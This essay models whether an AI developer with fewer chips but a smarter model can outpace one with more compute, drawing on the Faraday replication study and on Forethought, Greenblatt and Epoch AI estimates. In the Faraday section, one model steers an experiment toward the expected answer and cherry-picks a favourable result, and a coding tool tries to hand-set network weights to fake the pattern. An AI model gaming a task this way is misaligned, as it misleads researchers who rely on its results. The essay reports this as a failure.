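The AI company Inherent reversed the usual roles by having a small model use a much larger one as a tool. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter agent trained to replicate results from scientific papers. Faraday beat two much larger models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but it used GPT-5.5 as a coding tool, much as a human researcher would. By one estimate, GPT-5.5 has about 5 trillion parameters.

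In each task, the agent reads a paper with one figure removed, then has one hour on a seventh of a GPU to run the experiment and recreate the figure. The original experiment is often too large for this, so the agent must design a smaller one that tests the same claim. Falck and colleagues made 310 such tasks from 100 papers. They trained Faraday on the 242 tasks about machine learning and held out the other 68, which are about uses of AI in other sciences.

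On the held-out tasks, Faraday did better than both larger models 60% of the time. Its average score was 6% higher than Opus 4.8's and 8% higher than that of GPT-5.5 working alone. Before training, the same small model with the same coding tool was the weakest agent tested. Automatically rewriting GPT-5.5's instructions 24 times barely improved its results, so better prompting did not produce the same gain.

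Faraday's training seems to have improved its judgement about experiments. In one task it had to train a neural network to produce a regular pattern, and its first attempts failed. The coding tool tried to set the network's weights by hand, which would have produced the right pattern without testing the claim. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. GPT-5.5, working alone, steered the network towards the expected answer and then picked a favourable result.

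The scores come from an AI judge, and Faraday trained on that judge's scores, so some of its lead may come from learning what that judge scores highly. Human experts compared 41 of Faraday's attempts with those of the larger models and preferred Faraday's to both in 29 cases. But Falck and colleagues had chosen attempts that the judge rated much higher than the others, so this does not show that people would prefer Faraday's attempts on average.

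Faraday shows that the strongest model does not always have to be in charge. A small model can learn good judgement for one kind of task, even if it could not do all the work itself. But in replication somebody else has already chosen the question and the method, so success at it is only weak evidence that a small model could set a research agenda. Faraday also does little to increase the number of copies a developer can run, because each one still needs a large model to write its code.

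### Which model should do which task?

The choice depends on the cost of a useful result, including the cost of testing. Suppose a failed attempt does no harm and a reliable test catches it. If an attempt costs *w* with the small model and *s* with the large one, each test costs *e*, and their chances of success are *p*_w and *p*_s, the small model is cheaper per success when

*p*_w / *p*_s > (*w* + *e*) / (*s* + *e*).

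The right-hand side is the small model's cost per attempt divided by the large model's. The table uses assumed costs of $1 per attempt for the small model and $20 for the large one, which match the ratio of GPT-6 Luna's token prices to GPT-6 Sol's.

| Cost of one test | Success rate the small model needs, as a share of the large model's |
|---|---|
| $0 | 5% |
| $5 | 24% |
| $20 | 53% |
| $200 | 91% |
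| $2,000 | 99% |

In Kanke's tests, GPT-6 Luna's experiments were informative about 51% as often as GPT-6.1 Sol's. For a pair like that, the smaller model would be the better choice if each experiment cost less than about $19. Above that price, the larger model would be better, because the smaller model's wasted experiments would cost more than the developer saved on thinking. The same rule applies to a developer with a fixed stock of chips, with everything counted in chip-hours instead of dollars.

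Under this rule, a developer would use its distilled model for work such as cleaning data, writing small tests, reading logs and trying code changes that a computer can score in seconds. It would use its largest model to choose experiments that occupy thousands of chips and to decide what goes into the next training run. The largest model should also interpret surprising results, since no reliable test would catch a small model's mistakes. Some work can be split between them, with the small model drafting a hundred experiments and the large one picking the three to run. If the developer needs one kind of judgement thousands of times and can score it, training a small specialist like Faraday may be worthwhile.

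## How many weaker copies is a smarter copy worth?

Developer S has smarter copies and Developer M has more of them, so comparing the two developers requires knowing how many weaker copies can do as much research as one smarter copy. Nobody has measured this, but forecasters of AI progress have had to guess it because their models need a single figure for how much research a company's AIs can do.

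### Counting ability as extra copies

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, simulates AI progress after AI systems have taken over all AI research. It measures each improvement in AI software by the number of extra copies that would be equally useful. If a better model speeds up progress as much as doubling the number of copies would, it counts as one doubling.

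Davidson has explained the reasoning with an example. Perhaps no number of average researchers could match a genius, but some number could match people who are only slightly better than average. Suppose that making every researcher one standard deviation better speeds up progress by 1.5 times, and that tripling the number of researchers does the same. One standard deviation is then worth three times as many researchers. The parallel exponent λ, which sets how much extra copies add, must satisfy 3^λ = 1.5, so

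λ = ln 1.5 / ln 3 ≈ 0.37.

Davidson then repeats the step, assuming that each further standard deviation speeds up progress by another 1.5 times.

| Standard deviations above average | Pace of progress | Equivalent number of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 9 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 27 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 81 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 243 |

At about 5.7 standard deviations, progress is ten times as fast, which the model counts as having about 510 times as many researchers. Davidson doesn't think 510 times as many average people could achieve this. The model unrealistically converts ability into copies and assumes that extra copies keep helping at the same rate however many there are. Davidson hopes these two assumptions roughly cancel out, because most of the "copies" in the later stages of a simulation stand for greater ability. If they do, the result depends only on whether the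 first step is right and whether later steps are worth as much.

More generally, suppose that replacing a fleet with equally many better copies makes progress *q* times as fast. Each better copy is worth *N* weaker ones, where *N*^λ = *q*, so

*N* = *q*^(1/λ).

| Speedup from better copies (*q*) | Worth in copies if λ = 0.3 | If λ = 0.37 | If λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 2.2 | 14 | 8.4 | 3.7 |
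| 4 | 102 | 42 | 10 |
| 6.25 | 450 | 142 | 21 |

The last row uses the AI 2027 survey's median answer for replacing typical researchers with the best. The same improvement is worth 21 copies or 450, depending only on λ, because it takes many more copies to match a better one when each extra copy adds little.

The columns for 0.3 and 0.6 come from Forethought. Davidson and Houlden set λ to 0.6 for copies' thinking and weight thinking and experiment compute equally, at 0.5 each. With a fixed amount of experiment compute, the exponent on copies is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so thirty times as many copies would make progress 2.8 times as fast. Copies that think thirty times as fast would make it 5.5 times as fast, because the penalty for duplicated work in parallel doesn't apply to speed.

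### Ten times the copies or ten times the training?

Suppose a developer can either run ten times as many copies of its current model, or run the same number of copies of a model with ten times the effective training compute. The extra copies make progress 10^λ times as fast. If the better model makes it *m* times as fast, quality wins when *m* is greater than 10^λ, which is the same as

λ < log₁₀ *m*.

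Davidson has two estimates of *m*, one of which is about 4 and is implied by the settings in the Forethought paper. Davidson and Houlden treat each doubling of training efficiency as worth two doublings of copies. This is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. A tenfold gain in training efficiency is then worth 100 times as many copies, so *m* is 100^0.3 ≈ 4.

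The other estimate, 2.2, combines the AI 2027 survey with Greenblatt's guess that ten times the effective compute makes a model about 1.2 standard deviations better. If a company's best researchers are three standard deviations above its median researcher, and closing that gap speeds up research by 6.25 times, then an improvement of 1.2 standard deviations speeds it up by 6.25^(1.2/3) ≈ 2.1 times, which is close to the estimate.

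Fewer, smarter copies therefore make faster progress if λ is below 0.60 on the first estimate, or below 0.34 on the second. Forethought's overall exponent of 0.3 is below both thresholds. The 0.37 in Davidson's example and the 0.39 from the Stockfish chess program fall between them, so the answer depends on which estimate is right. At 0.75, which some growth projections use, more copies would make faster progress on either estimate.

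These thresholds assume that the better model takes no more compute to run, which might be true if the whole gain came from better methods. If the gain came instead from training with ten times as much compute, the model would be about 3.2 times as large, and the same chips would run about a third as many copies. The thresholds would then fall to 0.40 and 0.23.

Davidson thinks 4 may give ability too much weight, given the gap between the two estimates. But 2.2 may be too low, because Greenblatt's 1.2 standard deviations come on top of some extra copies and speed, and a developer that put the whole gain into ability would get more than 1.2.

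The lower estimate was originally 1.5 because Davidson had used the AI 2027 figure of 2.5 instead of 6.25. Davidson corrected it after someone pointed out the mistake. Davidson also worried that the lower estimate would make doubling the copies better than doubling effective training compute, which seemed wrong. With Forethought's exponent of 0.3, an estimate of 1.5 does imply this, because its base-10 logarithm (0.18) is less than 0.3. The corrected estimate of 2.2 does not, because its logarithm is 0.34.

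Both estimates could also be too low for a model that is better than every human researcher. Such a model may start by finding many ideas that are easy for it but that nobody before it could have found. A survey comparing median researchers with the best would largely miss this effect. Davidson suggests that comparing the tenth-best researcher with the best might reveal it.

### What does effective compute buy?

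In a post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses that a tenfold increase in effective compute could give a developer three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations better. This is one way to divide the gain, not necessarily the best.

The evidence for the third part comes from four comparisons.

| Comparison | Standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute |
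|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on human exams | about 1 |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 in programming and mathematics contests | about 1 |
| Brain size and IQ among people | 2 to 6 |
| A Go program, AlphaGo Zero, during training | 2 to 4 |

GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5. Its gain over GPT-3.5 ranged from 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, a US university entrance exam, to 1.9 on a calculus exam. The contest results are more consistent, with each OpenAI model about one standard deviation better than the last. OpenAI said o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, but Greenblatt had to guess the increase from o1-preview to o1.

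The figure for brains comes from the correlation between brain size and IQ. People whose brains are one standard deviation larger, or about 12% by volume, have IQs about 0.3 standard deviations higher. About 20 such increases would make a brain ten times as large and raise IQ by six standard deviations. But ten times the training compute makes an AI model only about three times as large, which would halve the gain. Age and genes may affect both brain size and IQ, so the correlation may overstate the effect of size itself.

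AlphaGo Zero went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat better than the best between hours 15 and 40 of one training run. Comparing two points in the same run can make progress look too fast, because a model partway through a run is usually worse than one built for that amount of compute. Greenblatt gives most weight to the record of language models and describes the result as a bit above one standard deviation, with huge error bars.

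Greenblatt also offers an alternative version based on rank, in which ten times the effective compute improves a model's rank among human professionals twentyfold, for example from 2,000th to 100th. The two versions give about the same result for someone 1.5 standard deviations above the median, which is about where Greenblatt places a typical employee of a leading AI company. Gaining another 1.2 standard deviations would improve that person's rank about 19-fold. The results diverge at higher skill levels, where people become rare more quickly. For someone three standard deviations above the median, gaining another 1.2 would improve rank about a hundredfold.

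Greenblatt prefers the version based on standard deviations overall but thinks the one based on rank may work better near the top of the human range, where AI progress has been slower than the standard-deviation version predicts. Far above that range, the rank version seems to predict progress that is too slow. Greenblatt expects that the best Go program a developer could now build would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths.

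With the numbers from Davidson's example, the gains in Greenblatt's bundle are fairly balanced. Having three times as many copies makes progress 1.5 times as fast, and making the copies 1.2 standard deviations better makes it about 1.6 times as fast. If progress also speeds up in proportion to the copies' extra speed, it becomes about 3 times as fast overall. A millionfold gain, Greenblatt's median guess for the first year after full automation, would turn 20,000 copies working at 50 times human speed into 20 million working at 200 times human speed, each about seven standard deviations better.

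### Three imaginary companies

When AIs take over research, the speed, number and quality of researchers may all rise at once. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland ask how much a company would lose if all three got worse. They imagine three companies with the same total computing, measured in years of work by one H100 chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
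|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | All like the median at a leading company | A mixed staff | All among the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

The 50 years represent one calendar year for researchers who think 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved in its week. If so, AutomatedCorp should make progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and Greenblatt's best guess is 20 times.

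The staff grows fivefold from SlowCorp to NormalCorp but fiftyfold from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp. Greenblatt chose these numbers to allow for crowding. If λ is 0.7 for the smaller increase and 0.3 for the larger, each increase makes progress about three times as fast (5^0.7 ≈ 3.1 and 50^0.3 ≈ 3.2).

The changes in researcher quality are harder to match between the two companies, because SlowCorp lacks the few excellent people who may set the direction for everyone else, whereas AutomatedCorp still has people that good and raises the rest to their level. If research depends mostly on a few such people, losing them would slow progress more than adding thousands like them would speed it up.

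A company may also balance its spending so that staff and chips are about equally scarce. Greenblatt compares this to growing wheat, where a hundredth of the usual water ruins the crop but a hundred times as much barely improves it. Greenblatt doubts that AI research is so finely balanced, and imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people but have the same computers. Human researchers would already look like AutomatedCorp's staff to them. The aliens' reasons for expecting large gains from faster thinking apply to people too, unless human speed is special.

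One reader of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* objected that SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher and not know how to use them. Laboratories have built their methods around today's ratio of staff to chips. A company that had always worked like SlowCorp would have learned to finish training runs in a day and to automate more of its testing, so it would fall less far behind. The reader still expected such a company to be slower than a normal one, but did not know by how much.

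The thought experiment gives one figure for the combined effect of greater speed, more copies and higher quality, so it doesn't isolate the effect of quality. Forethought's exponents imply that fifty times the speed and fifty times the copies would make progress about 23 times as fast (50^0.5 × 50^0.3), even with no gain in quality. That is more than Greenblatt's figure of 20 for all three changes. S and M run their copies at the same speed, so the thought experiment is little help in predicting which of them would win.

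### How good must S's copies be?

Suppose for now that thinking is the only thing that limits research. M's ten copies for each of S's make it 10^λ times as fast, so S needs copies good enough to speed up progress by the same factor. If one standard deviation is worth 1.5 times, S's copies must be

*z* = λ × ln 10 / ln 1.5 ≈ 5.7λ

standard deviations better than M's. The last column gives the effective training compute that S's model would need, using Davidson's two estimates of what a tenfold increase is worth.

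| λ | Speedup S needs from quality | Standard deviations | S's effective training compute, relative to M's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3 to 8 times |
| 0.37 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 4 to 12 times |
| 0.6 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 10 to 57 times |

At 0.37, S's copies must be about as far above M's as someone in the top 2% of a profession is above the median. At 0.6, they must be as far above M's as roughly the best person in 3,000 is above the median. S can therefore easily offset a tenfold lead in copies if extra copies add little, but will find it very hard if the copies work well together.

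If S's whole lead came from better training, M would have only five copies for each of S's. With λ at 0.37, S would then need a smaller speedup, of 1.8 times or about 1.5 standard deviations.

The columns for ability and training compute don't agree well. By Greenblatt's conversion, 2.1 standard deviations would take about 56 times the effective compute, while the training compute column gives 4 to 12. They differ mainly because Davidson chose 1.5 times per standard deviation as an illustration. The AI 2027 survey implies about 1.8, if its gap between median and best covers three standard deviations. At that rate, S would need only 1.4 standard deviations, or about 15 times the effective compute.

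### When experiments are the limit

M also has five times as much experiment compute as S. If both developers have more than enough copies to design, code and interpret every experiment their chips can run, M's tenfold lead in copies adds nothing. Progress then depends on how many experiments each developer runs and how much it learns from each one. If five times as many experiments make progress five times as fast, S needs five times M's research taste to keep up.

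Among human researchers, the AI Futures Model originally assumed that about three standard deviations multiply taste by 3.7. At that rate, five times the taste takes

*z* = 3 × ln 5 / ln 3.7 ≈ 3.7

standard deviations, more than the whole distance from a median researcher to a top one. (That the answer is also 3.7 is a coincidence.) S would have needed only 2.1 to offset M's tenfold lead in copies, with λ at 0.37. The fivefold shortage of experiments can therefore hurt S more than the tenfold shortage of copies.

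Five times is the upper end, because the last experiments a developer runs are probably less useful than the first. If progress rises with experiment compute to the power ε, S needs 5^ε times M's taste. With the AI Futures Model's default of 0.65, that is 2.8 times, or 2.4 standard deviations. With Forethought's 0.5, it is 2.2 times, or 1.8 standard deviations. The shortage of experiments hurts S more than the shortage of copies when 5^ε is greater than 10^λ, which means

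ε > 1.43λ.

For experiments to be S's main problem, ε has to be above 0.43 if λ is 0.3, above 0.53 if λ is 0.37, and above 0.86 if λ is 0.6. Experiments are therefore more likely to be S's main problem when extra copies add little.

In practice, both shortages may matter at once. In Forethought's formula, M's extra copies make it 10^0.3 ≈ 2.0 times as fast as S, and its extra experiment compute makes it 5^0.5 ≈ 2.2 times as fast, so together they make it about 4.5 times as fast. If each standard deviation makes research 1.5 times as fast, S would need to be about 3.7 standard deviations better to keep up. Even then, slightly more than half of S's disadvantage comes from having less experiment compute.

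The gap between human researchers may be a poor guide to how hard it is for a model to gain a large advantage. On TasteVal, Opus 5.0 needed one-eighth as much experiment compute as Opus 4.5. An advantage that looks almost impossible among people may therefore take only a few model releases, at least on tasks with a clear score.

### Where the conversion breaks down

Almost every number in this calculation is a guess. Nobody has measured λ for copies of an AI model. Davidson's 1.5 is an illustration, Greenblatt's 1.2 comes from a handful of rough comparisons, and the survey behind 6.25 had eight respondents. Small errors in these numbers cause large errors in the answer, because the number of copies that a better one is worth depends on 1/λ. Using 0.3 for λ instead of 0.37, for example, more than triples the number of copies the best researchers are worth.

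The conversion also assumes that λ stays the same however many copies there are. It fails if a project can use only a limited amount of research effort at once, as Trammell argues, or if the weaker model cannot make some improvements at all. In either case, no number of weaker copies could match a smarter one.

A shortage of experiments can have this effect too. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers what happens if thinking can replace experiments about as easily as labour replaces machinery in US manufacturing. One estimate of that elasticity of substitution is 0.7. Extra thinking could then make progress at most about six times as fast. With equal weights on thinking and experiments, ten times as many copies would make progress 2.4 times as fast, and a hundred times as many would make it 3.9 times as fast. Adding copies could not produce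 the 6.25-fold speedup that the AI 2027 respondents expected from better researchers.

If better researchers count only as more thinking, they run into the same limit. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) avoids this by treating taste separately, so better taste still multiplies the value of every experiment after extra coding has stopped helping much. Forethought's approach has to count the same improvement as extra copies, even when the company already has more copies than it can use.

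Standard deviations become less meaningful outside the human range. Greenblatt sees large differences between good AI researchers and the best, so he doesn't expect the returns to ability to collapse just above the level of the best human. But they could fall sharply soon after that, and data on people can't show where. A single figure for an AI model's ability can also mislead, because the model may be far better than any human at some parts of research and only average at others.

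## Can a developer with less compute and a smarter model stay ahead?

Developer S's model may be good enough today to make up for Developer M's extra copies and experiments. But both companies use their current models to build the next ones, so a lead in quality can grow with each generation or disappear. S also has to gain that lead initially with a fifth of M's chips.

### Getting ahead with less compute

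In April 2026 Epoch AI considered how companies with a tenth of their rivals' compute could compete. Many Chinese developers are in roughly this position. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A company with less compute can find better methods faster than its rivals, copy their methods, or train on the outputs of their models. Only better methods of its own could put it ahead, since copying and training on outputs mainly help it catch up. Each of these closes the gap only if it helps the smaller company more than the larger one.

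A shortage of compute may encourage invention. DeepSeek, for example, developed a way to reduce the memory a model needs while running, and a cheaper form of training by trial and error. A company with small training runs can also take more risks, because a failed run costs less. But Epoch AI thinks the larger companies are more likely to innovate faster, because they can run more experiments and pay researchers more. A junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Many of the most important advances, such as reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering), came from OpenAI and Google.

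Some discoveries also help a developer more if it has more chips. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. In training runs of 10^15 operations, the Transformer matched the LSTM with about a sixth of the compute. At 10^17 operations, it needed only a 28th. If the saving keeps growing at that rate, a developer with five times the compute gets about 1.7 times as much benefit from the same discovery. S might also try such an idea in a small test, see little benefit and drop it. However, 10^17 operations is about a billionth of a large modern training run, so the trend may not continue to that scale.

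Developers can copy each other's methods quickly, and large companies copy small ones too. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, a small academic team had built one that scored about 80% on a standard accuracy measure, against AlphaFold 2's 90%. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. But a company that copies a method still needs time to make it work and train a new model, and its rivals keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu AI used much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying had not replaced their own research.

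Epoch AI considers training on a rival's outputs the most promising way for a developer to make up for having less compute. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distill DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, judging by Anthropic's accusations. The evidence is patchy, but Epoch AI thinks it suggests that training this way could cut the compute a developer needs severalfold. It concludes that a tenfold compute disadvantage is probably still too large to overcome, though it doesn't rule out a breakthrough as big as reasoning models.

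S's disadvantage is only fivefold, so a several-fold saving could offset much of it. But M's outputs can help S only while M's model is better in some way. To get and stay ahead, S has to find methods that M lacks.

### How much compute do the leading models need?

Anthropic's own figures suggest that methods matter a great deal. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated these figures and that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than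 its competitors. However, Anthropic can't see its competitors' figures.

Yet Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two claims are compatible because the final training run uses only a small part of a large company's compute. Suppose an H100 chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations would then cost about $170 million. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The run would cost less than 2% of that. Much of the rest pays for serving customers, but plenty remains for experiments.

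Anthropic is therefore a poor example of Developer S, because it has an enormous stock of chips with which to find its excellent methods. Its figures show that good methods can greatly reduce the compute needed for a training run, but not that a company with few chips could have discovered them. The figures do suggest that such a company could afford to use the methods once it had them, since many developers can raise $170 million, and this makes Anthropic's research secrets very valuable to competitors.

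The causes of Anthropic's recent acceleration are also disputed. METR estimated that AI accounted for 80% of it. Tadepalli argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its research compute as AI made its researchers more productive. Allowing for this brings AI's share below 50%. The calculation uses a formula from Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, although Tadepalli says the main result doesn't depend on that exact formula. If S and M had equally good models, M would progress about 7.3 times as fast as S under this formula (10^0.55 × 5^0.45), compared with 4.5 times under Forethought's exponents.

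Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of its progress. In October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, it reported no significant speedup and attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. In late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) uses the term to mean AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI may have begun to help more between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have been describing help that had not yet changed the overall trend. The October account deserves more weight because it drew on the company's measurements, whereas Kavukcuoglu was speaking in an interview.

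### The lag of Chinese and open-weight models

Chinese developers have worked under chip restrictions for years, so their progress is a rough test of how much compute matters. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that their models had not fallen far behind the leading American ones on its index of benchmark results. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the frontier by a roughly constant amount of time. In December the best open-weight models, which were Chinese, were still some months behind.

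Epoch AI tentatively attributes the steady lag to an overall gap in compute that hasn't changed much either. But the lag would also stay constant if Chinese developers mostly copied American advances a few months after they came out. Tighter export controls should lengthen the lag if compute sets it, but if copying does, the lag depends more on how quickly ideas and model outputs spread.

DeepSeek's R1 is probably the best evidence that a developer with less compute and a smarter model could stay ahead. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations, and its speculative figure for OpenAI's o1 is ten times higher. R1 nearly matched o1 on some benchmarks, but o1 came first and showed everyone that the approach worked. None of Epoch AI's examples shows a developer with little compute taking the lead and holding it.

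The lag may also grow. American companies are building data centres with millions of chips, and export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has said the gap may be widening.

### When better researchers build better researchers

Suppose S does get ahead. If both companies had the same number of copies and the same experiments, research would go *q* times as fast with S's model as with M's. Under Forethought's exponents, M's extra copies and experiments make its research 4.5 times as fast, so S's actual pace is *q*/4.5 times M's.

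Now suppose that M's research during each generation makes its next model 1.5 times as good at research. If S works at the same pace, its model improves by the same factor and *q* doesn't change. If S works twice as fast, its model improves by 1.5². In general,

next *q* = *q* × 1.5^(*q*/4.5 − 1).

The table shows S's lead, *q*, in four cases. In the third, ideas get harder to find as S's model improves, so a lead of *q* raises S's pace by only √*q*. In the fourth, M copies enough from S to cut *q* by a fifth each generation. All these numbers except the 4.5 are invented.

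| Generation | Lead starts at 6 | Lead starts at 4 | Starts at 6, ideas get harder | Starts at 6, M copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 12 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 24 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| M's model becomes better | never | generation 10 | generation 8 | generation 7 |

A lead above 4.5 grows and a lead below it shrinks, so small differences at the start can decide which developer ends up ahead. S would probably run short of experiments long before its lead reached the 24 in the first column, so that column shouldn't be taken literally. But even in the columns where S eventually loses, it has the better model for at least six generations. If a generation takes six months, that is at least three years, which may be enough if S's goal is to reach a particular capability first.

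S needs a larger lead when ideas get harder to find. In the third case, √*q* has to exceed 4.5, so *q* has to be above about 20. If the difficulty rose in direct proportion to *q*, S would work at 1/4.5 of M's pace however good its model was, and no lead would last. M would still be finding the easier improvements that S had already made. This effect, which β represents in Jones's equation, helps whichever developer is behind.

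Compounding may already have begun at Anthropic. The company's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much, if AI plausibly caused the increase. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has crossed this threshold. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a company can speed up without increasing its lead over competitors, because their models are improving too.

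Some measured progress in algorithms may also depend on growing compute. If a new method saves more compute in larger training runs, part of its benefit disappears when runs stop growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this weakens the case for rapid progress on a fixed stock of chips, but guesses that the effect is small. Companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and compute doesn't grow enough in that time to inflate the figures much. Davidson asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

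### How M can use S's discoveries

The fourth column of the table shows how sensitive a lead is to copying. With a starting lead of 6, S's research would raise *q* by about 14% in the first generation. M can therefore stop the lead from growing by removing only about 13% of it.

M can also put a stolen or copied idea to use faster. Suppose S discovers a new training method and needs 90 days to train a model with it. M learns of the method 60 days later. If M can use five times as many chips efficiently, it can do the same training run in 18 days and finish on day 78, twelve days before S. M would probably need longer, because very large runs are hard to spread over more chips. The example also assumes that M can make the method work immediately. But the delay before M learns of the method may be shorter than 60 days. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced reasoning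 models within about two weeks of o1's announcement.

S and M can each hire the other's researchers. A researcher who leaves S takes knowledge of what worked and, often more usefully, what didn't. But M has more money and chips to offer, and S has more secrets to lose if its lead comes from better methods.

The worst case for S is the theft of its model's weights. M could then run S's model on its own chips, with five times as many copies as S and five times the experiment compute. By Forethought's exponents, M would do research about 3.6 times as fast as S (5^0.3 × 5^0.5). S would lose its whole advantage in model quality, though it would still know the methods that produced the model, which could help it train the next one. Publishing the weights, as many Chinese developers do, can win users, but it would give M the same advantage as theft.

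### What if the models converge?

A third possibility is that neither compute nor ideas will separate the leading models for long. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that diminishing returns will make the capabilities of large and small developers' models converge. They compare a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000 on training with a leading one whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware and better algorithms, which together multiply what a dollar buys by about 3.9 each year.

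They use a standard formula for training loss, which here means cross-entropy:

*L* = 1.7 + 1070 × *C*^(−0.155),

where *C* is effective compute. No amount of compute removes the 1.7. The leading developer pulls ahead at first, but each further increase in compute buys it less. Both models approach the same limit, and under these settings the gap is largest after about 3.3 years. With an older estimate of the returns to compute, Gundlach and colleagues put the peak at about ten years.

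For S and M, the formula implies that five times as much compute removes 22% of the remaining avoidable loss (1 − 5^(−0.155)). If both companies grow equally fast, that share stays the same while the avoidable loss shrinks. If both raised spending 3.6-fold a year and used the same algorithms, the absolute gap between their losses would shrink by about a third each year.

Convergence would favour M, even though it looks at first like good news for the developer with fewer chips. It would erode S's lead too, since an advantage in methods works like extra effective compute. Once the two models were about equally good at research, M could still run more copies and more experiments, so S needs its model to stay clearly better.

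But training loss may be a poor guide to research ability. According to Kaplan's figures, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical loss after their first stage of training. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, because later training by trial and error improved them by different amounts. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. These comparisons are rough because the companies measure loss on different data and tested the models in different ways.

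Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their model applies when AIs learn from trial and error or from data they generate themselves. They also note that small differences matter more in long tasks, and that the gap might keep growing in competitive settings, where one side looks for the other's weaknesses.

Their data on real models is mixed. Models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had moved much closer to the best available ones on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. But in a comparison of models of similar size, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing. So it seems easier to make good models cheap to use than cheap to train. A customer can benefit from a larger company's price cuts, but S would need to train its own model to lead.

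### Export controls

Export controls reduce copies, experiments and training at the same time. If they halved S's chips and S divided the remaining chips as before, it would have half as many copies and half as much experiment compute. By Forethought's exponents, this would immediately slow S's research to about 57% of its previous pace. Its next model would then have half the training compute, which would slow S further, to between 38% and 45% of that previous pace, by Davidson's two estimates of what training compute is worth.

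Export controls become more powerful as AI takes over research. A company that loses access to chips keeps its human researchers, but it can run fewer copies of a model that does research. Epoch AI points out that the leading companies can run more copies of the best models to speed up their own research. That could widen the gap in capabilities even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

Export controls on chips don't stop a developer from learning its rivals' methods or training on their outputs. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad or buy smuggled ones, and China is trying to make more of its own. Epoch AI expects the American lead to narrow only a little over the next two or three years but is much less certain after that.

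Other evidence suggests that algorithms can improve without enormous experiments. Barnett, in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop 36 innovations found in Meta's LLaMA 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled each year. Barnett still concluded that caps on compute alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But the list covers only ideas that made it into successful models, and a laboratory also spends compute on ideas that fail. Tadepalli views compute restrictions more favourably, because attributing more of Anthropic's acceleration to research compute implies that limiting it would slow progress more.

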